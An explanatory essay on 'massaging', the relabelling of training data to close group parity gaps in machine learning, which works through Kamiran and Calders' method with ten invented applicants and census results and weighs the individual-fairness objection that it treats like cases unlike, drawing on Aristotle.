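# Relabelling Training Data for Group Fairness: Does It Treat Like Cases Unlike?

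## What relabelling, group fairness and individual fairness are

Relabelling means changing some of the recorded outcomes in a set of past cases before training a model on them. An employer, for example, may want to train a model on its past hiring records to sort new applicants. If the records favour men over women, the model will probably favour men too. The employer can change some of the women's recorded refusals to acceptances, and some of the men's acceptances to refusals, so that both groups have the same acceptance rate in the training data. Nobody gains or loses a job at this stage, because the employer changes only the copy of the records used for training. The best-known procedure is what Kamiran and Calders (2011) called "massaging" in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*.

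The aim of relabelling is group fairness, which compares how often different groups receive a good outcome. Critics object to relabelling on grounds of individual fairness, which compares one person's treatment with that of similar people.

### How a model learns from past decisions

Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that has for years recorded details of job candidates and whether a company hired them. Each candidate is a row in a table. The columns that describe the candidate, such as highest degree or type of job, are the features, and the column that records whether the candidate was hired is the label.

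To train a model, a program searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible. A decision tree is a simple rule of this kind. It sorts past candidates into smaller and smaller batches through a series of questions, such as whether the job is a board position and whether the candidate has a degree. It then uses the same questions to place a new candidate in one of the batches, and assigns the outcome that was most common there.

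The model therefore has no independent standard of a good candidate. In the bureau's records, companies had systematically favoured white men for senior board positions, and a model trained on those records would go on favouring them. Training rewards this, because accuracy normally means agreement with the labels. If a company once turned down a strong candidate because she was a woman, a model that also turns her down counts as correct.

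Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcomes and those that a fair decision-maker would have reached. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give examples from outside hiring: arrest records reflect where the police patrol, and medical records miss illnesses in patients who had poor access to a doctor. To test how much harm label bias does, they changed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in seven data sets, trained models on the result and tested them on unaltered data. Label bias did more harm than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group, which much of the earlier literature had blamed. It did the most harm in combination with features that reveal group membership.

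### The parity gap

The protected group is the group with the lower rate of favourable outcomes, which the intervention is meant to help. The advantaged group is the one it is compared with. The parity gap is the difference between their rates:

parity gap = (advantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes) − (protected group's rate of favourable outcomes)

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the measure with ten invented applicants, five men and five women. The outcomes are as follows, sorted by the type of job each person applied for.

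| Job type | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Education | no applicants | 0 of 3 |
| All jobs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Men succeeded 80% of the time and women 40%, so the parity gap is 40 percentage points. Statistical parity means that this gap is zero. Under parity, three of the same six jobs would go to men and three to women.

The formula applies equally well to a model's decisions about new people. The gap in those decisions can differ from the gap in the labels the model was trained on, and it is the one that matters when judging a relabelled system.

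A gap alone does not prove that anyone behaved unfairly. All three of the refused women had applied for jobs in education, where nobody was hired. The employer may look down on work that women tend to apply for, or the education posts may have had stricter requirements. The table does not show which. Statistical parity does not depend on the reason for a gap. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, explain it with a university that must admit equal percentages from two populations whether or not one is better qualified on average.

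Other group measures take into account qualification as recorded by the labels. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that compare the model's error rates across groups, and others that compare how often its favourable predictions prove right. Both rely on the labels being trustworthy. Relabelling is motivated by the suspicion that the labels are the problem, and it aims at statistical parity instead.

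### Why deleting the group attribute does not remove the gap

An alternative to relabelling is to delete the column for sex or ethnicity and train on the rest, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". But without the column for sex, a program trained on the ten applicants can still learn the rule "refuse applicants for education jobs, accept everyone else", which matches nine of the ten labels. This rule doesn't use sex, yet it accepts all five men and only two of the five women, a gap of 60 points compared with 40 in the original decisions.

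Job type serves here as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership. Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI*, give the example of zip code, which is a strong indicator of race in many American cities. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, discusses the distinction between simple proxies, where one feature is tied to the protected characteristic, and complex proxies, where several features are jointly tied to it. A lender can easily remove a single telltale column, but a complex proxy is harder to deal with because each of its columns may look harmless.

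Kamiran and Calders measured the effect on real data. Their main example is a set of census records on 48,842 people, in which the label is whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. (Income is a stand-in here, since nobody decided to grant or refuse it.) The gap between men and women in the labels was 19.45 points. A decision tree trained with the column for sex had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions. Without that column the gap was 16.65. They ran the same comparison on three other data sets:

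| Data set | Gap with the group attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Communities and crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

The remaining columns explain the census result. One of them records a person's place in the household, with "husband" and "wife" among the possible values, so the tree could often separate men from women without the sex column. In the Dutch data, deletion halved the gap, but the remaining gap of almost 18 points is still large. Deletion sometimes helps, but an organisation cannot rely on it.

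Kamiran and Calders also tried deleting the features most closely correlated with sex. This usually narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy, because those features also help predict income.

Relabelling keeps the proxies in the data but weakens their link with the outcome. If more of the women who applied for education jobs are labelled as hired, applying for such a job becomes a weaker sign of refusal. Relabelling requires knowing each past applicant's group, but the finished model does not need to know a new applicant's. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they thought it contradictory to use sex in a decision that was not supposed to depend on it. A model is group-blind if it does not receive group membership when it decides, even if group membership was used to prepare its training data.

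### Individual fairness

Statistical parity fixes how many people from each group succeed, but not which ones. An employer could hire the best three men and then pick three women at random, and the gap would be zero, though the strongest woman might well lose her place to a weaker one. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) worked through several cases of this kind, in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from one person's point of view.

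They proposed a different condition, that people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly. This has become the standard meaning of individual fairness. The idea comes from the maxim, usually credited to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. Dwork and colleagues also expressed their condition mathematically as the Lipschitz condition, which limits how far two people's chances may differ according to how different the people are.

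The condition depends on what "similar" means. Two applicants may have the same degree but different experience, or the same experience gained in different countries. Applying the condition requires a similarity metric, a function that measures how different two people are for one kind of decision. Dwork and colleagues admitted that finding a justified metric was among the hardest parts of their proposal. They wanted the metric to be public and open to challenge, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

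This difficulty has affected what people measure in practice. A parity gap can be calculated with a few lines of arithmetic, but to build a similarity metric someone has to argue for what matters in a job or a loan. Das and colleagues examined 60 public software projects that applied fairness tools to real-world problems. Some used group measures and many used basic counts such as false positives, but none measured individual fairness. Someone who inherits a relabelled system will probably find a report on the parity gap, but is much less likely to find a check on whether similar people received similar answers.

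Group fairness and individual fairness can conflict. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an employer whose model favours men and who adjusts it to even out interview invitations between men and women. A man who is not invited then complains that women with very similar qualifications were. Binns believes that both kinds of fairness rest on the same moral concerns, and that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly. Even if he is right about the principles, the employer should still answer the man's complaint.

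### Where relabelling fits, and who offers it

Engineers can act against a parity gap at three points:

- Before training (pre-processing), they change the data. Besides relabelling, they can give some past cases more weight than others, or alter the features.
- During training (in-processing), they change the learning procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for predictions that depend on group membership.
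- After training (post-processing), they leave the model alone and adjust its decisions, often by setting a different pass mark for each group.

Relabelling belongs to the first of these. One attraction is that any ordinary training program can run on the altered data unmodified. The drawback is that the intervention is hard to detect afterwards, because a changed label looks like any other unless the organisation has kept the original records. An auditor can see a separate pass mark directly.

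Das and colleagues surveyed 13 open-source fairness libraries (packages of ready-made code) and found relabelling methods in two of the less popular ones. EthicML includes massaging, and ThemisML includes a method named "relabelling". They found neither method in the two most widely followed libraries, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). However, AIF360's documentation lists "optimized preprocessing", which edits features and labels together.

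The survey is out of date in listing Aequitas, a toolkit that began at the University of Chicago, as able only to detect bias. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) had by then described an extension with 15 methods for reducing bias. The current *aequitas* documentation from Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) includes both "Massaging" and the related "Label Flipping". Another Python library, scikit-fair, also includes Massaging, and its *Preprocessing* guide shows the whole operation in three lines of code.

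It is much less clear how many organisations use these tools for real decisions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a catalogue entry that suggests relabelling borderline cases in old hiring records. But of the projects with a real-world purpose that Das and colleagues examined, eleven resampled or reweighted their data and none relabelled it. Das and colleagues looked only at public code, and banks and employers rarely publish theirs.

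Suppose an employer relabels its records and trains a model on them. A man applies whose qualifications match those of several men the employer hired in earlier years. In the altered records some of those men now count as refused, and the model refuses him. Like the man in Binns's example, he can point to women who did better with similar qualifications. He can also point out that men just like him got the job, and that he did not because someone changed their records. Boswell and Prakash regard this as a breach of the rule that like cases be treated alike. Can changing old labels to equalise groups wrong an individual who resembles people who were accepted before?

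## How the labels to change are chosen: a worked example

Whether relabelling wrongs anyone depends partly on whose labels change. An employer with a few thousand old records could close a parity gap in a huge number of ways, each leaving different people marked as refused. Kamiran and Calders first proposed a rule for choosing in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), which introduced massaging and tested it on credit approvals. They wanted to remove the gap with the "least intrusive modifications" to the data. Their longer paper keeps the rule but allows any scoring program, not just the one they first used.

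### The steps

1. Train a preliminary model, the ranker, on the original records. The ranker gives every past case a score, which estimates how likely a favourable outcome was.
2. List the protected-group members who have an unfavourable label, from the highest score down. These are the candidates for promotion, a change from unfavourable to favourable.
3. List the advantaged-group members who have a favourable label, from the lowest score up. These are the candidates for demotion, the opposite change.
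4. Calculate M, the number of pairs of labels to change:

   M = parity gap × (size of protected group) × (size of advantaged group) / (number of all cases)

5. Change the first M labels on each list.
6. Train the final model on the altered records. It can be a different kind of model from the ranker.

If the protected group is women, then women who got the job and men who didn't get it are on neither list, so their labels stay the same.

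The formula for M follows from the definition of the gap. Suppose the records cover *a* men, of whom *x* have a favourable label, and *p* women, of whom *y* do. The gap is x/a − y/p. After M demotions and M promotions it becomes

(x − M)/a − (y + M)/p = gap − M × (1/a + 1/p)

The sum 1/a + 1/p equals (a + p)/(a × p), where a + p is the total number of cases. Setting the new gap to zero and solving for M gives the formula in step 4. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which very slightly favours the protected group.

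### The ten applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the rule with the ten invented job applicants whose results by job type appeared earlier. The full table below includes the ranker's scores and, in the last column, the labels after massaging.

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Original label | Score | Label after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 98% | Hired |
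| Man | Native | University | Board | Hired | 89% | Hired |
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 98% | Hired |
| Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Hired | 69% | **Refused** |
| Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Refused | 30% | Refused |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Refused | 2% | Refused |
| Woman | Native | High school | Education | Refused | 40% | **Hired** |
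| Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Hired | 76% | Hired |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Refused | 2% | Refused |
| Woman | Native | High school | Board | Hired | 93% | Hired |

The gap is 40 points, so M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. One pair of changes is enough.

The promotion list holds the three refused women, with scores of 40%, 2% and 2%. The woman at the top is a native with a high school education who applied for an education job, and her label changes to "hired". The demotion list holds the four hired men, with scores of 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. The man at the top is a non-native with a high school education who applied for a healthcare job, and his label changes to "refused". The altered records contain three hired men and three hired women, so the gap is zero and the total number hired is still six.

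### Why borderline cases, and why the total stays the same

Many models accept a person whose score is above 50% and refuse anyone below it. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) describe first changing the labels of people whose scores are close to 50%. These are usually the refused women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest.

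Relabelling starts with the least certain cases to limit the loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy is lost when a model's predictions are changed to reduce the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. For a perfect model, with the total number of acceptances held fixed, each point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by 2 × (protected group's share of all cases) × (advantaged group's share) points. If the groups are the same size, that is half a point of accuracy for every point of gap. An imperfect model can lose less if its scores are used to choose which predictions to change. The first changes then fall on the cases it was least sure of, and some of them correct mistakes. The loss per point grows as the changes reach clearer cases. Kamiran and Calders found this pattern in census data with three kinds of model, and they use the same reasoning to choose which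 training labels to change.

The rule picks the demoted man because changing his label does little damage to accuracy, which is no evidence that he got his job unfairly. Kamiran and Calders avoided assuming which past labels were wrong, because that would have biased their tests in favour of methods based on the same assumption. When presenting a related method, they suggest that borderline cases are more likely to have been affected by discrimination. This is plausible, since prejudice can decide a close call more easily than a clear one, but they did not test it.

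The total number of acceptances stays the same because favourable outcomes are often scarce. A bank has limited money to lend, and a university has limited places. If relabelling added acceptances, the final model would probably accept more people than the organisation could take. Kamiran and Calders therefore match every promotion with a demotion. The new applicant's complaint depends on this choice, because promoting women alone would leave every man's label unchanged.

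They measured accuracy against the original labels, although they conceded that "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable" when those labels come from a biased process.

### Side effects in the ten records

Kamiran and Calders end the example once the gap is zero. The calculations below start from their table but are not in their paper.

The demoted man scored higher than the promoted woman, 69% against 40%, which suggests that he lost his place to a weaker candidate. How well the scores support that conclusion depends largely on how the ranker arrived at them.

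The ranker is a naive Bayes model. It starts from the overall odds of being hired and multiplies them by one factor for each feature. The factor for "non-native", for example, is the share of non-natives among the hired divided by their share among the refused. The model adds one to each count so that no factor is zero. It then converts the final odds to a score with the formula odds / (1 + odds). A hand calculation reproduces all ten published scores to within about a point. The table below shows the factors for the two people whose labels changed, and the factors for new applicants with the same features after retraining on the altered records.

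| Factor | Man, original records | Woman, original records | Man, altered records | Woman, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Sex | 1.88 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | 0.38 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 5.25 |
| Degree | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Job type | 1.17 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Final odds | 2.23 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 7.41 |
| Score | 69% | 40% | 17% | 88% |

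In the original records, his lead comes entirely from the factor for sex. Without the column for sex, both score 54%. The records therefore don't support the claim that either was the better candidate, unless being a man counts as a qualification.

Ethnicity lowered his score as much as her choice of an education job lowered hers. If he had been a native with the same degree and job type, the ranker would have given him about 93%. The lowest score among the hired men would then have been 89%, and the native man with the university degree would have been first on the demotion list. The rule was meant to correct a bias against women, but it picked this man because of his ethnicity. This can happen whenever the old records disadvantage a minority within the advantaged group. The ranker learns from those records, so it tends to give the minority's successful members lower scores, which puts them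 near the top of the demotion list.

The change widens the ethnic gap from 58 points to 100. Companies had originally hired five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives. The demoted man was that one non-native, and the changed records show all six natives hired and none of the non-natives. Knowing only whether each applicant is a native is now enough to predict all ten labels correctly, up from eight before the change. A decision tree trained on these records could use that attribute alone, in which case it would accept men and women at equal rates but reject every non-native.

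The table has only four non-natives, so one changed label moves their rate by 25 points. The effect would normally be smaller in a large data set. But M depends on one division of people into two groups, and the procedure does not protect groups divided in any other way. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by gender may introduce discrimination by age. Anyone who relabels data can easily check for this by calculating the gap for every relevant characteristic before and after the change.

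Now suppose a new man applies, also a non-native with a high school education who wants a healthcare job. His only match in the original records got the job, but massaging changed that man's label to "refused". A model that copies the outcome of the most similar past case would accept the new applicant before massaging and refuse him after it.

A retrained naive Bayes model refuses him too, with a score of 17%. A new applicant with the promoted woman's features scores 88%. The factor for sex is now exactly 1, as intended, and the factors for their job types have become equal, so all of the difference between the two scores comes from ethnicity. A model trained without the column for sex would accept both, each with a score of 54%. Across the ten applicants, it would still accept four of the men and three of the women, a gap of 20 points. In this example, massaging closes that remaining gap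 by refusing the non-native man.

### The census experiment

Kamiran and Calders ran their main test on the census income records described earlier, which cover 16,192 women and 32,650 men and have a gap of 19.45 points. The formula gives

M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842 ≈ 2,105.3

which rounds up to 2,106 pairs. That is 4,212 changed labels, or 8.6% of the data. (Promoting women alone would take about 3,150 changes, but would raise the number of favourable labels by 27%.)

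The share of eligible people whose labels change is higher than 8.6%. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) reports that 23.93% of the people in this data set have a high income. Together with the gap, this implies a rate of about 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. Massaging the full data set would then relabel about 21% of the high-earning men as low earners, and about 15% of the low-earning women as high earners. More than half of the women marked as high earners afterwards would have that label only because of massaging. The rule has to go a long way down both lists to make this many changes, so the "borderline" cases are more than a handful.

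To test the method, Kamiran and Calders divided the data into ten parts. They massaged nine parts, trained a model on them, and compared its predictions with the unaltered labels in the tenth. They repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They tried two rankers and five final models, and compared massaging with several other ways of preparing the data.

One experiment used a naive Bayes ranker and a nearest-neighbour model, which decides each new case by a vote among the *k* most similar past cases. As *k* varied from 1 to 19, the gap stayed below 4 points and accuracy stayed between about 80% and 82%. For comparison, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time.

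Their clearest before-and-after figures come from preferential sampling, a method closely related to massaging that duplicates some borderline records and deletes others but doesn't change any labels. With a decision tree, it reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of a small gap and high accuracy in the census test. The methods also reduced the gap considerably on the Dutch census and the data on communities and crimes, with little loss of accuracy.

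These results were good by the standards Kamiran and Calders had set. However, Kamiran and colleagues state that data preparation cannot guarantee that a model trained on balanced labels will be balanced.

In the nearest-neighbour experiment, both the gap and accuracy rose as *k* increased. The choice of *k* also affects new applicants. When *k* is 1, the model gives an applicant the label of the most similar past case, even if that label was changed. When *k* is 19, the other eighteen votes will often outweigh a changed label. Kamiran and Calders concluded that someone whose first priority is a small gap should choose a model that is sensitive to individual labels. They did not discuss how such a model makes a new applicant's result depend heavily on whether somebody relabelled the most similar past applicant.

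### What the tests left out

Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy and the parity gap, but not whether similar people received similar decisions. Neither figure can substitute for that measurement, because two models can have the same accuracy and the same gap but refuse different people.

Kamiran and Calders came close to this question when they discussed a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini. The method compares how a person's nearest neighbours in each group fared, treats a large difference as a sign of discrimination, and relabels until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders thought the resulting data was probably legally preferable to massaged data because it would contain fewer "illegal inconsistencies". They were unsure whether a model trained on it would still show a gap between the groups. They did not count the inconsistencies that massaging leaves behind.

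Researchers still use massaging as a point of comparison, often with the same kind of test. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) compares it with a new method for correcting bias and reports predictive performance and the parity gap.

Calders himself later criticised this way of judging methods. Goethals and colleagues examined seven other ways of reducing bias on five data sets, and measured how far each one changed the order of people within the same group. Their measure is 1 if the order stays the same and close to 0 if the old and new orders are unrelated. On the census data, one method that rebuilds the features scored 0.002 for women and 0.034 for men, so a woman's old position among women barely predicted her new one. A second method, designed to preserve the order within each group, scored 0.73 and 0.76. Goethals and colleagues argue that this reshuffling makes sense only if the old scores ranked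 people of the same group wrongly, and that the methods do not explicitly assume this.

They did not test massaging, but the ten applicants include a small example of the same thing. Originally, the woman who got a healthcare job scored 76%, and the woman who was later promoted scored 40%. After retraining on the altered records, a new applicant like the promoted woman scores 88%, and one like the woman in healthcare scores 86%.

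## The new applicant's complaint

In the example with ten invented records, a new man was refused a job that the demoted applicant, his only earlier match, had got. Boswell and Prakash base an objection to massaging on a similar situation involving court cases. Plato, who is outside the protected group, brings a case before an AI system trained on massaged records. His case resembles a set of past cases, S, that ended favourably, but massaging has switched their labels to unfavourable, so the system decides against him. Boswell and Prakash conclude that this violates both Aristotle's principle of equality and individual fairness.

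### The argument in steps

1. Plato is outside the protected group, and his case is like the cases in S.
2. The cases in S ended favourably.
3. Massaging changes the labels of S to unfavourable.
4. Because of this change, the trained model decides against Plato.
5. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike.
6. Therefore the decision against Plato is unfair to him.

### Which cases can be in S

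The argument needs S to be a set of successful people who scored above 50%, but low enough for massaging to reach them. Massaging demotes successful people starting with the lowest scores, and the first it reaches may have scored below 50%, meaning that most people like them did not succeed. A model trained on the original records would probably refuse a newcomer like them anyway, so massaging would make no difference to him.

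If the parity gap is small, such cases are close to the border, and Plato's similarity to S proves less than it seems. If the ranker's scores are accurate, four in ten people with a score of 60% were unsuccessful. Plato can cite the six who succeeded, but a court could reply that he is just as similar to the four who did not.

When the gap between the groups is large, the method relabels applicants far from the border. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online course on fair machine learning, works through a different set of ten invented applicants. Five of the six citizens have a favourable label, but only one of the four noncitizens does. The formula gives 1.4 pairs of changes, which rounds up to two. (In so small a table, rounding up reverses the gap, leaving 75% of noncitizens and 50% of citizens with a favourable label.) The demoted citizens have scores of 66% and 90%, and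 the promoted noncitizens have scores of 44% and 9%. A new citizen who resembles the applicant with the 90% score has a much stronger complaint than someone near the border.

### Whether Plato loses

Premise 3 requires massaging to change the labels of a whole set of similar cases. This is less contrived than it may look. A ranker gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so their labels tend to change together.

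Suppose an employer's records include ten men and three women who are identical apart from their sex. The employer hired six of the men and one of the women, so the men's score is about 60%. If massaging reaches that score in the list of hired men, it will normally demote all six. Suppose it also promotes the two women who weren't hired. The records now show all three women as hired and none of the ten men. The table below gives the result for a new applicant with the same features if the model follows the majority.

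| Model and new applicant | Original records | Altered records |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees sex, man | Accepts (6 of 10 hired) | Refuses (0 of 10) |
| Model that sees sex, woman | Refuses (1 of 3) | Accepts (3 of 3) |
| Group-blind model, man or woman | Accepts (7 of 13) | Refuses (3 of 13) |

If the model uses sex as an input, it rejects Plato and accepts a woman who is otherwise identical to him. A group-blind model rejects them both, although it would have accepted the woman if the training data had not been massaged. Most people in the data with these features were men, so massaging demoted more of them than it promoted.

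With a different mix of people, Plato would get the job. Suppose the employer hired two of three men and five of ten women. If massaging demotes both hired men and promotes the five rejected women, the records show ten successes out of thirteen. A group-blind model then accepts everyone with these features, including Plato, even though every label in S has changed.

Premise 4 is therefore true for some models and some applicants. To find out which, an organisation can train its model once on the original records and once on the altered ones, then compare the two models' decisions for each applicant.

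### What happens to the people in S

The people in S keep the jobs or judgments they received, so only a newcomer like Plato has lost anything. Gupta and Kamble (2018) point out in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* that new laws similarly govern future decisions but seldom alter past rulings.

The altered record itself may seem unfair, and Boswell and Prakash's title refers to "fake" data. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) had already warned that the law might forbid modified labels because they could count as "falsified" data. It proposed reweighting past cases instead of changing their labels. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe altered data more charitably, as an approximate sample from a hypothetical population in which the fairness condition holds. On that reading, a changed label is no longer a report of what happened to someone.

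But correct labels would not necessarily help Plato. If the employer changes no labels but gives enough extra weight to the men it refused, the model will still refuse him. His complaint is that he has done worse than people like him, and that can happen under any method of closing the gap.

### Which principle he can appeal to

Boswell and Prakash say that massaging aims at individual fairness, but by their own account of the method it aims at group fairness. Kamiran and Calders define its target by the parity gap alone. This error doesn't defeat the argument, because a method can violate a principle it wasn't designed to satisfy. But since massaging aims at group fairness, it hasn't failed at its own task when Plato loses.

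*iFlipper* (2022) describes a kind of relabelling that does aim at individual fairness. It counts a violation whenever two similar people have different labels, and changes labels so that similar people's labels match as far as possible. By this count, massaging makes the labels of the thirteen applicants in the table more consistent, reducing the violations from 42 to 30. The 26 violations between two men or between two women disappear, but those between a man and a woman rise from 16 to 30. Whether massaging treats like cases more alike therefore depends on which people one compares.

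Premise 5 also faces a more radical challenge. Binns notes another of Aristotle's maxims, that some matters are too particular for general rules. Later legal writers took this to mean that a decision-maker should assess each person individually, without relying on rules drawn from similar earlier cases. If that is right, Plato shouldn't rest his claim on S at all. But this doesn't help a defender of massaging much, because every model trained on past cases classifies people by their likeness to others.

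### Three comparisons

Boswell and Prakash's argument runs together three comparisons:

- **Comparison (a):** the new applicant against similar people who succeeded in the past.
- **Comparison (b):** the new applicant against members of the protected group who succeed now, although they are similar to him or have lower scores.
- **Comparison (c):** the new applicant against other people in his own group who are applying now.

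The story about S supports only comparison (a). The appeal to individual fairness introduces the other two comparisons, because Dwork and colleagues' condition compares people who face the same decision rule.

### Comparison (a): similar people in the past

Gupta and Kamble explain why the order of decisions matters here. Two similar people apply to a bank, which lends one far more than the other. If the smaller loan came first, the bank may have treated that borrower fairly, as long as similar earlier borrowers hadn't received more. If the larger loan came first, the later borrower can cite it as a precedent. Plato is in that later borrower's position. Gupta and Kamble find the same expectation of consistency with the past in courts that follow precedent, and among shoppers who judge a price by what they paid before.

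Any newcomer who fares worse than similar earlier people can make this complaint, including members of the protected group. In the example of the thirteen applicants, the group-blind model refuses a new woman although the employer once hired a woman with exactly her features. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a related harm in an early warning system that flags struggling students so that advisors can help them. One fairness correction removed the flag from an additional 4% of international students, although there had been no reason to reassess their risk. The correction adjusted a finished system's predictions rather than relabelling data, but a student who lost the flag could still point to similar students who had kept theirs before the correction.

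On its own, comparison (a) proves too much, since it would also count against an employer that had raised its standards or had fewer jobs to fill. Such an employer could tell Plato that his qualifications fell short or that there were too few vacancies. After massaging, the reason is a gap between two groups, and nothing about him or the job has changed. How good that reason is depends largely on whether the people who succeeded earlier deserved to.

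### Comparison (b): members of the protected group

Only people outside the protected group can make this complaint. It is clearest when the model uses sex as an input, as in the first two rows of the table, where the model rejects Plato and accepts a woman whose other features are identical. Kamiran and Calders wanted models to decide without the group attribute partly because using it could lead to "reverse discrimination". A group-blind model must give the same answer to Plato and a woman who differs from him only in sex.

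The new applicant may still lose to a woman with a lower score. How strong that complaint is depends on what the score measures. In the ten invented records, the demoted man outscored the promoted woman only because of how the ranker treated sex, so his lead is poor evidence that he was the better candidate.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated a case with better evidence. An employer had hired solely on years of work experience, which averaged 11 for men and 5 for women. The researchers then applied a method that uses sex during training but produces a group-blind model. Massaging followed by training without the sex column fits this description, though they did not test massaging itself. The new model came close to parity by using hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex.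 A short-haired man could now lose to a long-haired woman with less experience. He has a strong complaint, because the employer had previously considered only experience and had not directly considered sex.

Lipton and colleagues also show that if the other features reveal sex completely, a sufficiently powerful group-blind model can treat men and women as differently as a model that sees sex. Leaving out the sex column does not then rule out comparison (b).

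Many people may feel they have this complaint. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that bias-reduction methods significantly lowered the advantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, depending on the method. It warns that people in that group may see the methods as biased against them and resist their use. But a lower rate for the group doesn't establish that anyone lost to a similar or weaker candidate, so it can't show whether the complaints are justified.

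### Comparison (c): people in the same group

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Boswell and Prakash in print, but later papers make similar complaints. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) describes two corrected models with the same accuracy and the same group fairness. One closes the gap by refusing a man the old model accepted, and the other by accepting a woman the old model refused. If the organisation picks the first model without giving a reason, the man can ask why it refused "this individual rather than other men".

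Their experiments suggest that the answer often depends on which method happens to be used. They trained several corrected models to similar levels of accuracy and group fairness on each of five data sets. In every data set, fewer than 9% of the people whose outcomes were changed by at least one method had them changed by all of the methods. Results also varied by chance between runs of the same method. On the census data, one method changed the outcomes of about 19% of people in an average run, but only 0.06% had their outcomes changed in all ten runs.

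Massaging is less exposed to this objection. It demotes the men with the lowest scores, so the employer has a reason for choosing them. Krco and colleagues included a method that changes the least certain predictions of a finished model, and it affected the same people every time. But a stable rule isn't necessarily fair, because if the ranker has learned a prejudice against some of the men, the rule will pick them every time.

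Goethals and colleagues give an example in which bias can be corrected without changing anyone's rank within their own group. In it, women earn 10% less than men at every level of education, purely because of bias. The old scores still rank the men correctly among themselves, and likewise the women, so a lower pass mark for women is enough to correct the bias. If a method reorders the men in this situation, some of them have a justified complaint.

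Members of the protected group can make comparison (c) as well. In Lipton and colleagues' simulation, the new rule favoured women with longer hair, so some short-haired women lost jobs they would have got under the old rule. The correction was supposed to help women, yet these applicants lost out because of a feature that had nothing to do with the work.

The new non-native man in the ten invented records has all three complaints. He fares worse than his earlier match and worse than a woman with a lower score. He also scores 17% after massaging, while a native man with the same degree and job type scores 88%.

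## Deciding which cases count as alike

Each of the non-native man's three complaints depends on his being like someone else, and the employer could deny each likeness. It could reply that the earlier man applied under a different policy, that the successful woman had overcome obstacles he never faced, and that the native man has a different background. Judging these replies requires knowing which differences matter for the job, and the maxim "treat like cases alike" does not specify them.

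### Aristotle's flutes

Boswell and Prakash take their principle of equality from Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a distribution between two people as just when their shares are in the same ratio as their merit. If merit is measured by work done, someone who did twice as much as a colleague should get twice the pay. He writes that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Treating different cases the same therefore also violates the principle.

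The ratio between two people depends on what counts as merit. Aristotle observes that everyone wants distribution by merit but people disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy identify it with being a free citizen, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. So a democrat and an oligarch both accept distribution by merit but disagree about whether a rich citizen and a poor one are equals.

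In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks "equality or inequality of what?", using flutes as an example. Among equally skilled players, those of better birth have no claim to better flutes, because birth does not help anyone play. The best player should have the best flute even if someone else is far ahead in birth and beauty, and even if these are greater goods than flute-playing. A quality is relevant if it contributes to the use of the thing being given out. Aristotle let birth and wealth count towards political office on similar grounds, since he thought a state needed free and tax-paying citizens to run it. A modern reader can accept his test while rejecting his view of what office requires.

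In hiring, the test counts against both the original preference for men and the relabelling. Being a man does not help anyone do the job, so an employer who preferred men broke the principle before anyone relabelled the records. But a gap between men's and women's hiring rates does not make Plato any worse at the job. On Aristotle's terms, the employer could defend rejecting him only by arguing that his score overstated his ability, or that the job serves some further purpose that the make-up of the workforce helps to achieve. A university that wants a diverse student body might make the second argument.

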